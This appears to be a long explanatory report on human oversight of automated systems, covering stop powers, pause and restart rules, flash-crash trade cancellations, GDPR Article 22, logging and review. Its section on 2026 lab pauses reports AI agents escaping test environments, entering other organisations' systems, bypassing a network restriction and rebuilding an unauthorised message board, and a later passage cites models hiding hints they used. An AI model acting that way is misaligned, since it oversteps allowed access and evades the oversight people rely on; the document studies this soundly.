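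| Switch the program off | Monitoring stops too | Nobody sees what an attacker does next |

The first command is usually the safest to offer a tired technician at night, because it prevents further mistakes and preserves the evidence. The technician should have to confirm the other two with someone else, unless a patient is in danger.

She also needs a way to give the command that doesn't depend on the machine she is stopping. If the program disconnects the hospital's network, a stop button on a web page on that network won't work. A physical switch in the server room works without the network, but she may be at home. The hospital probably needs a switch and a separate mobile connection, and should test each with the main network down.

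### How many people should be able to stop it

Giving more people the power to stop a system makes it more likely that someone will stop it in time, but also that someone will stop it by mistake. In an invented example, each person who can stop the system has a 10% chance of noticing a serious fault in time and acting on it, and wrongly stops the system once every five years on average.

| Who may stop it | Chance that somebody stops a real fault | Wrongful stops a year |
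|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 0.2 |
| Any one of 20 people | 88% | 4 |
| Any two of 20 people together | 61% | Close to 0 |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. It assumes that people notice faults independently, which is too optimistic if they all rely on the same screen. If a wrongful stop causes half an hour of inconvenience, four a year are worth accepting for an 88% chance of catching a disaster. If each wrongful stop delayed operations or left the hospital open to attack, requiring two people might be better, though finding the second person takes time.

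Authority to stop a machine is worth little if using it damages a person's career. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes its model from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. The paper sets out three questions for companies that build advanced AI, which it would also apply to hospitals: who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes; who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

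A good answer, in their view, includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation should admit that. The requirement for a used or tested stop is the most useful of the four because it is easy to check and hard to satisfy with a policy document. The hospital could meet it in an afternoon by having an outside engineer watch the technician stop the program during a drill.

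Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Many stops may mean that people are vigilant, or that weak earlier controls make too many stops necessary. They would rather count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also want later reviews to judge whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not how it turned out. This protects a technician who stops the program because of an apparent fault that turns out to be a real attack. It should protect her equally if she had good reason not to stop the program, or she will stop it whenever she is in doubt.

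The paper draws on theories of regulation, accountability and high-reliability organisations, but acknowledges that none of them establishes that its measures would work. One of its examples shows the limit of formal powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

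### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Trading pauses on stock exchanges usually end after a set time. When two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, they had to decide for themselves when it was safe to resume.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both discovered that AI agents in tests had escaped their intended environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth. A trigger that depends on people recognising a danger can therefore fire two months late, even inside a company with full access to its own records.

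OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. The largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

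Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. As of early October, there was no prominent report that the pause had ended.

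The companies first chose narrow pauses, which let other work continue and probably made it easier to decide to pause. A narrow pause works if the company has correctly identified the source of the danger. The September incident shows that a company can restart in good faith and soon have to stop again. It doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, because the fault may have been new.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an episode from the summer in which OpenAI's agents had been using a message board that nobody had authorised. The company rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped the board. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another. The repair had removed the first board but left the agents able, and apparently inclined, to replace it.

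The condition that OpenAI gave for resuming in September, that it must be confident in its safeguards, is a weak restart rule because outsiders can't tell whether the company has met it, though it is reasonable for a careful company to want that confidence. Outsiders also couldn't have kept any of these pauses in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that, by October, no leading laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

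One proposal would give a designated person power over a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A contract would establish the role at first, and later a law would. The holder would not report to the company's chief executive, and all the laboratories would contribute to a pool that funds the role. A concern would go from a named senior manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at every step.

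Competition is the strongest objection to a company binding itself in this way. A laboratory that pauses alone may lose its lead while the others continue, and the world may be no safer. Stock exchanges had a similar problem when only one of them slowed trading, and the SEC solved it by making them all pause together. No authority can yet do this for AI laboratories in different countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask each company to start by publishing who holds the power to stop and what must be finished before the next step, which it can do alone. That would commit a laboratory to very little, but others could see when it broke its own rule.

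### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart grows the longer a pause lasts, because people can see what is being lost but not the accident the pause may be preventing. An institution should therefore write the conditions for restarting before it needs them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest listing the tests to complete, the incidents to review and the uncertainties that somebody must resolve or openly accept. They call questions left over from one stage when the next begins "review debt". An organisation can still cheat by writing an easy list. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such rules only move the judgement to whoever defines and checks the conditions, so they want an outsider to do the checking and publish any exception.

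Before restarting the network-defence program, the hospital's manager might require a known cause, a repair tested by an engineer who didn't write it, and the agreement of the wards. As with approvals, whoever decides should gain nothing from saying yes. The manager also has to choose what happens if nobody decides. Staying paused is the better default when the fault was dangerous and people can monitor the network manually for a while. If nobody can, the program might automatically regain limited powers, such as isolating one workstation an hour.

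Restarting in stages tests whether a fix worked, at low risk. Suppose engineers are 80% sure they have fixed the program, and an unfixed program would make a mistake in one isolation out of ten. The manager lets the program propose isolations, and the technician checks each one before it takes effect.

| Proposals checked without finding a mistake | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
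| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.4% |

After 20 sound proposals, for example, the chance is (0.2 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.2 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.8), or about 3%. She could require 20 sound proposals before letting the program work on office workstations, and 40 before letting it work on anything a ward depends on.

The calculation fails if the fault appears only under special conditions. The program isolated the medication server because of a backup job, so 40 proposals without a fault on a weekday afternoon would be almost no evidence of whether it would do so again. Before restarting the program, the engineers should run that backup on a test network at 3:10 a.m., and then again at a time the program hasn't been given in advance.

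## Review, reversal and records after the action

An institution can let the machine act at full speed and have an accountable person review the result afterwards. She may confirm the action, reverse it or compensate the people it harmed.

A reviewer can fully undo an automated system's mistake only until other people act on it. Suppose a bank's fraud program freezes a customer's account 50 milliseconds after an unusual payment request, and a reviewer sees the case at nine the next morning. If the payment was for a sofa, she unfreezes the account and the customer gets the sofa a day late. If it was the deposit on a flat, the seller may have accepted another offer overnight, in which case unfreezing the account restores the customer's access to the money but doesn't recover the flat.

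Suppose 10% of the mistakes that are still reversible become permanent each hour. A reviewer who gets to cases after one hour can reverse 90% of the mistakes. After six hours she can reverse 53%, and after a day only 8%. With these invented figures, a bank would gain far more from adding an evening shift than from a more thorough review the next morning.

Compensation can come later, but someone has to value the loss and fund the payment. If a customer misses out on a flat, the customer and the bank may never agree on how much that loss is worth.

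Review also gives the reviewer a decision of her own to answer for. She can explain why an account stayed frozen after her review, even if she can't explain why the program froze it.

### Cancelling trades after 6 May 2010

US exchanges reversed thousands of machine-speed trades after the crash of 6 May 2010, when buyers for some shares briefly disappeared. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, could be sold for $40 at 2:45 p.m. and $41 minutes later, so, as Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* pointed out, nobody meant to sell them for a penny in between.

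According to the SEC, officials from each market worked out a common test as trading closed that day. They would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. for which

|trade price − last price at or before 2:40| ÷ last price at or before 2:40 ≥ 60%.

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. These were fewer than 0.3% of the trades made in those 20 minutes. About 70% of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

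Under the test, some traders gained and others lost on either side of the 60% line. In the example below, someone sold 100 shares whose price was $40 each at 2:40 and soon returned to that level.

| Sale price | Distance from $40 | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | Almost 100% | Gets the shares back | Loses a gain of $3,999 |
| $15 | 62.5% | Gets the shares back | Loses a gain of $2,500 |
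| $17 | 57.5% | Loses $2,300 | Keeps a gain of $2,300 |
| $34 | 15% | Loses $600 | Keeps a gain of $600 |

The seller at $17 got a better price than the seller at $15 but ended up $2,300 worse off. Many people were in that position. In exchange-traded funds alone, the exchanges let about 21,700 trades stand at prices 10% to 60% below their 2:40 level, more than all the trades they cancelled.

One investor who lost money told Financial Advisor that he had placed a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. A computer sold his fund shares at $41.15 before they rebounded to $57.71. His sale price was about 29% below the later price, less than half the gap the test required. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010) estimated that more than $2 billion in individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in that half-hour. She calculated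 that those investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the closing price.

Cancelling trades also harmed traders who had relied on them. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them minutes later at $38, gaining $23,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she owes 1,000 shares she doesn't have. If she buys them at $40, she loses $2,000 instead.

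FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* lists possible cancellations among the factors that trading firms weighed during the crash, after their automatic systems had paused. The official report, in an extract reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. The power to reverse trades may therefore have kept some buyers away when sellers most needed them. Even a review that doesn't delay automated decisions can change how people behave beforehand if they can't predict its outcome.

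### More predictable cancellations

Officials chose the 60% line after the event. The existing rules set minimum distances of 3% to 10% during normal trading hours, but let the exchanges choose a higher figure, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010). BATS, one of the exchanges, blamed the late announcement on the time it took everyone to agree on a percentage.

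The order, issued in September 2010, approved fixed distances for most large events.

| Event | Distance from the reference price that leads to cancellation |
|---|---|
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% |
| A single share that triggers its own trading pause | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above that |

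On 6 May, the 30% threshold would have protected the seller at $17, but the investor who sold his fund shares about 29% too low would probably still have been left out. Any fixed threshold treats some similar people differently, but traders who know it in advance can take it into account. Officials kept some discretion because they could still choose the reference price in an event affecting many securities.

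Wellington Management, an investment company, told the SEC that preventing bad trades would be better than cancelling them. The price bands that exchanges introduced in 2013 do this, and they have largely replaced cancellation during the main trading day. In September 2022, the SEC approved a rule for one exchange that lets trades inside the bands stand except in a few listed situations. NYSE Arca then proposed to copy the rule, and argues in its Federal Register notice (2022) that letting these trades stand gives traders more certainty.

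One exception covers bands calculated from a wrong price. Suppose a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, so that each new share should be worth $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the exchange's computers correctly calculate a band of $4.50 to $5.50 and let the mispriced trades through. An officer of the exchange can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel those trades. Cancellation remains more widely available outside the main trading day, when, according to the notice, the bands don't apply.

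### An individual's right to a review

The exchanges reviewed trades on their own initiative, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an individual can start a review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers decisions about people, so it would probably apply to the frozen bank account but not to the hospital's isolated server.

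The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The bank's customer could explain that the payment was a deposit on a flat, dispute the freeze and ask for an employee to review it. The review is worth little unless the employee has the authority to unfreeze the account.

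The GDPR normally gives organisations a month to answer such a request, which they can extend by two months in complicated cases. That may be quick enough to correct a credit record but far too slow to save the flat. Because people can still have a legal right to reversal after it is no longer practically possible, a bank that freezes accounts in milliseconds should set itself a deadline in hours.

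In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The case, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The agency replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

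The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could give the woman a proper answer, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no one invokes it. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law exempted this kind of scoring.

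The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of reversal, because SCHUFA can correct a score but only the lender can grant the loan.

In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a machine used their data. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving them a complicated formula is not.

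UK law now relies more on review after the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with rules that took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation may generally make significant decisions this way if it informs the person affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

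The European Commission proposed a change in the same direction in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, said it would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that member states had dropped the change in a first compromise text. The wider data-law proposal was still under discussion on 1 June, when the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) went to member states' ambassadors.

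### Huq's objection and a reply

These laws assume that people have an interest in a human decision. The legal scholar Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for a general right to one:

- Humans might make more accurate decisions across the whole population.
- The person affected might need a chance to take part and to hear reasons.
- A machine's decision might be insufficiently reasoned, or might treat people as members of a group.
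- Automated decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of the four supports a general right to a human decision. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The ability to give reasons doesn't clearly favour people either, because human minds are also opaque. Huq adds that people help build and use every such system, so a claim to a human decision is about when people get involved.

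He would usually prefer that people have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A program is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, 95% of the accounts it rates as 95% likely to be fraudulent should turn out to be fraudulent.

The best reply is that calibration describes a group of cases, and a calibrated program can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose the bank freezes 1,000 accounts with that 95% rating. If the program is perfectly calibrated, 50 of them belong to innocent people, who now can't use their money. These people know things that aren't in the program's data, such as why they made the payment. If 40 of them and 10 of the 950 fraudsters ask for a review, 80% of the cases the reviewer sees are mistakes. She can correct many of them without being better than the program at judging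 accounts in general.

Huq describes a woman in Arkansas who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right to challenge such decisions, which is a narrower demand than having a human make them.

Much of Huq's argument still holds despite this reply. The reply supports involving a person after the decision, when there is something new to consider. If the customer has no new facts and the reviewer sees only the program's rating, the reviewer may repeat it or replace a good decision with a worse one. A well-calibrated first decision and human review of disputed cases work well together, provided the review comes before the harm is permanent.

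### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer who arrives hours later depends on what the institution recorded at the time. If the hospital's program isolates the office workstation that the nurses borrowed, a useful record might look like this invented example.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the machine knew | 900 files rewritten in ten seconds; the inventory listed an office workstation |
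| Which limits applied | Version 7, signed by the IT operations manager; third isolation of 12 allowed that hour |
| Who was alerted, and when | On-call technician; alert sent 10:02:11, opened 10:09:40 |
| What that person saw | A copy of the screen, which did not mention the ward |
| Who held control | The program until 10:10:05, then the technician |
| What was done | Isolated 10:02:11; reconnected 10:10:20 |

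The entries show that the program stayed within its limits and that the inventory was wrong. They also show that no one opened the alert for more than seven minutes, and that the technician reconnected the computer within 40 seconds of reading it. A record of the action alone would have shown only an eight-minute outage. The hospital should store the record where the program can't alter it, and keep the version of the software and the limits that applied at the time.

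UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a recorder that mainly tracks whether the driver or the system was in control. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when the driver overrides it, and when it issues a transition demand and why. It also logs emergency and minimum-risk manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. The software version must be identifiable, and the data must survive a serious crash.

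Suppose the recorder shows a transition demand at 14:02:10, the driver taking the wheel at 14:02:16 and a collision at 14:02:17. An investigator can tell that the driver had been in control for about a second, but those entries don't show what the driver was looking at or whether they had understood the danger. The one-second tolerance in the timestamps also matters at motorway speeds.

Financial markets need much finer timing. EU rules require firms that use high-frequency trading techniques to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time, and to record events to the microsecond. Suppose one firm logs sending an order two milliseconds after another firm logs a fall in the price. If their clocks could differ by five milliseconds, nobody could tell which came first. Under the EU limit, the clocks can differ by at most 0.2 milliseconds,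 so the fall clearly came first.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically. Providers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act mostly leaves open what the logs must contain, but for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, they must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

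These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Legislators split the AI proposals from the data-law ones so that they could postpone the duties before that date (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Institutions that use such systems before then should decide for themselves what to log.

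### Why a log does not show reasons

Even a complete log of actions leaves out why anyone took them. A record of a firm's sales doesn't show whether it was protecting itself against a loss, following a customer's instruction or suffering a software fault. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators had records of millions of trades, but Berman (2010) explained in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that prices and volumes alone could not show which trade had led the fall. The official report relied on extensive interviews with traders to confirm how activity had spread between markets.

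Reviewing a machine's decision is harder because there may be nobody to interview. An AI model can write an explanation, but it may not match what produced the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) planted hints in test questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases on average.

Engineers can get better evidence by rerunning the same version of the program on the stored inputs with one of them changed. If the hospital's program no longer isolates the workstation once the inventory lists it as part of a ward, the isolation depended on the wrong entry. This test only works if the hospital kept the inputs and the software. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested that showing how a different input would have changed the result might be enough of an explanation.

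A test of this kind finds the cause of an action but doesn't justify it. The manager who let the program isolate office workstations has to explain why she allowed it. She should write down her reasons when she signs the limits, because months later she may remember them as better than they were.

### Which cases to review

A program may take far more actions than anyone can examine. Suppose it takes a million a year, of which 1,000 are mistaken. Most mistakes cost 100, but ten cost 50,000 each and are among the 3,000 largest losses. Assume for now that a reviewer needs two minutes per case and recognises every mistake she sees.

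| What she reviews | Hours a year | Mistakes found | Share of the harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | About 33,300 | 1,000 | 100% |
| A random sample of 3,000 | 100 | About 3 | About 0.3% |
| The 3,000 largest losses | 100 | At least 10 | At least 83% |

Reviewing every case would take about 20 full-time staff, who would see only one mistake in 1,000 cases and would probably become less attentive. Full review makes sense for serious actions that are few in number, such as server isolations.

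Reviewing the largest losses is the most efficient way to find serious harm, so it is the best way to choose cases for reversal or compensation. But it does not measure how often the program is wrong. It misses mistakes that happened to do no damage this time, and harm that nobody has recorded.

A random sample finds very little of the harm, but it shows whether errors are common. With one error in 1,000, each case has a 99.9% chance of being sound. The chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one error is

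1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the reviewer finds no errors, she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If she finds exactly one, the rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 120,000 and one in 540, so a sample large enough to reveal a problem may still be too small to estimate how common it is.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she catches only 20% of errors, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 45%, and she would need 15,000 cases to get back to 95%. An institution should therefore test its reviewers with known errors before relying on a clean sample.

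The institution could divide 100 available hours between 1,500 random cases and the 1,500 largest losses. The random half would still have a 78% chance of including an error. Complaints should have separate staff time, because the people who make them may know something the program didn't. Complaints can't replace the random sample, because they won't reveal mistakes in people's favour, such as a fraudulent payment that the program let through.

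To reverse mistakes, the reviewer should draw the sample every day, since a yearly sample finds most of them too late. When she finds one, she should look for its cause and then search all the records for other cases that share it. For example, if the program isolated a borrowed workstation because its inventory entry was wrong, she could find the other borrowed workstations that it might isolate next.

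## Who answers for a decision that passed between machine and person

Each time a decision passes between a machine and a person, someone else can claim that another party made it. Suppose the hospital's manager signs limits in March that let the network-defence program isolate pharmacy computers, provided that the on-call technician has four seconds to object. One night in June, the program mistakes a stocktaking job for ransomware. The technician doesn't object, the computer goes offline, and a patient gets an antibiotic five hours late. The board hears four accounts:

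- The manager gave the technician a veto, which she did not use.
- The technician had four seconds, and all her screen showed was that the program had detected an attack.
- The supplier's detector stayed within its advertised error rate, and the hospital chose where to use it.
- The engineer who scheduled the stocktake didn't know that the program monitored that computer.

All four accounts can be true. A good record would show who held control at each moment, but the board would still have to work out what each of them should answer for.

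### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when machines learn, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the machine will behave. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

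Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which ground is easy to cross, but drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered since landing. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so some errors are part of how they work rather than defects.

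Matthias's argument shows that nobody could have predicted the vehicle would enter that particular hole. But somebody could have foreseen that it might misjudge the ground, and somebody decided it was good enough to send. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers.

His argument is stronger for blame than for accountability. If the people who sent the vehicle took every reasonable precaution, none of them deserves blame for an accident they could not have foreseen. But they can still be required to explain those precautions, as they must be under Bovens's definition of accountability.

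### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the public often blames the person nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument measured the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the part of the plant where the accident began. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

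Certification rules can have a similar effect. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and no certificate covered how well the crew and the automation worked together. When such a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed under these rules.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, but by then investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her article examines public perceptions through a few chosen cases, so it can't show how often operators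 are blamed unfairly, but it gives the hospital's board a reason not to name a culprit on the first morning.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the employee might face charges. Elish's article, published the following year, used the case as an example for this reason.

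Most of the times below come from *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The emergency braking entry comes from the preliminary findings in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down |
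| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg, then classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.3 s | It calculates that emergency braking is needed, which Uber has disabled |
| 0.2 s | It begins to slow the car and warns the operator |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 43 mph when it detected Herzberg, so it covered more than 100 metres between then and the impact. The warning came less than four metres before the impact.

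The NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal test crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division had contributed, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Uber kept the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking off while its own system was driving. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Investigators also criticised weak federal and state oversight of such tests, according to TTNews' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*.

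Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to prevent erratic driving, and that it relied on the operator to intervene. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

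Uber settled with the family, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any form. But a private settlement requires no public explanation. The NTSB could question Uber and publish its findings, but it could not punish the company. No court examined the decisions to disable the brakes and remove the second operator.

The operator only partly fits Elish's description. A 0.2-second warning was too short for anyone to use, but her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could therefore fairly answer for looking at her phone, but not for the car's failure to recognise a pedestrian or Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention.

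### People who are liable but not in control

Institutions can make a person answerable for a machine's decision without giving that person enough time to question it. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic except for a person who approves their output. A border guard in the European Union has 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, so a guard who also receives a computer's warnings has little time to question them. Wagner observes that the law tends to regulate either human decisions or automated ones, so a nominal reviewer may end up liable for a machine's decision.

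Content moderators face a similar difficulty. Before they see a post, an AI system has already selected which posts are suspicious and which to remove without asking them. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) concludes that accountability belongs with the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review, because the reviewers have responsibility without power.

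Clyde also argues that nobody would need the automation if there were enough people to review every decision properly. This holds for systems where people check everything, but not for referral, where a person may have ample time for the one case in a hundred that reaches her.

### Meaningful human control

Designers need to know what gives a person control if presence alone does not. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported it before anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

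The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If either had been different, the system should have acted differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies but was later found to rely on snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

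The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when the system acts.

The hospital's manager set the program's limits three months before it took the pharmacy computer offline. She wanted to stop ransomware without interrupting care. The program responds to rapid file changes, which a stocktaking job also causes. It also has no information about whether a patient is waiting for a drug, so it would have acted the same way however urgent the prescription was. The system therefore fails the tracking condition in this case. It can still meet the tracing condition if she understood these weaknesses when she signed and knew that she would have to answer for them.

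The technician had only four seconds. Planted cases, like those used to test whether reviewers catch errors, can show whether the system responds to her reasons. These results are invented.

| Time to object | She objects when there is a good reason | She objects when there is none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| 100 s | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

With four seconds to decide, she stops the program almost as often when there is no reason to as when there is one, so her presence hardly makes the system more responsive to human reasons. The hospital also can't trace the isolation to her understanding, because she had no time to find out about the stocktake, however well she may know the program in general. If no one else involved, including the manager, understood the program, the isolation was not under meaningful human control, even though a person with a veto was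 watching.

The technician does have a duty she can carry out at human speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A technician who tries the veto in a drill can report that four seconds is too short. If the manager keeps the four-second window anyway, the technician's report is strong evidence that the manager should answer for that choice.

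The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons matter when the manager, the nurse and the patient disagree. A system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad aim, because control is necessary for good results but doesn't guarantee them.

### A formal analysis of who decides what

Chiodo and colleagues classify systems by how a person's answers enter the calculation. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can calculate in principle. An oracle machine is a computer that can query an outside source and use the answers. In their version, the source is a person, who may be wrong, tired or inconsistent.

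A question counts as a real query only if the answer can change the possible outputs. The three setups below differ in the number and position of their real queries. Here x is the data, g is the machine's calculation, and f is the person's answer.

| Setup | Calculation | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | g(x), or nothing if the person stops it | The technician can only allow or block an isolation |
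| Endpoint action | f(g(x)) | The program offers several responses and she picks one |
| Involved interaction | q₁ = g₁(x), a₁ = f(q₁), q₂ = g₂(x, a₁), and so on | The program asks whether a backup was due, then which wards use the server, and builds a plan from her answers |

Approval gates and veto windows usually count as trivial monitoring, because the person can only accept or refuse what the machine proposes. A system can also become trivial monitoring without any change to its design. Chiodo and colleagues argue that in the SCHUFA case, lenders who simply applied the credit scores added nothing to the calculation. An institution can test for this by replacing the person with a fixed rule, such as "refuse everyone below 600". If the results stay the same, the person contributed no judgement.

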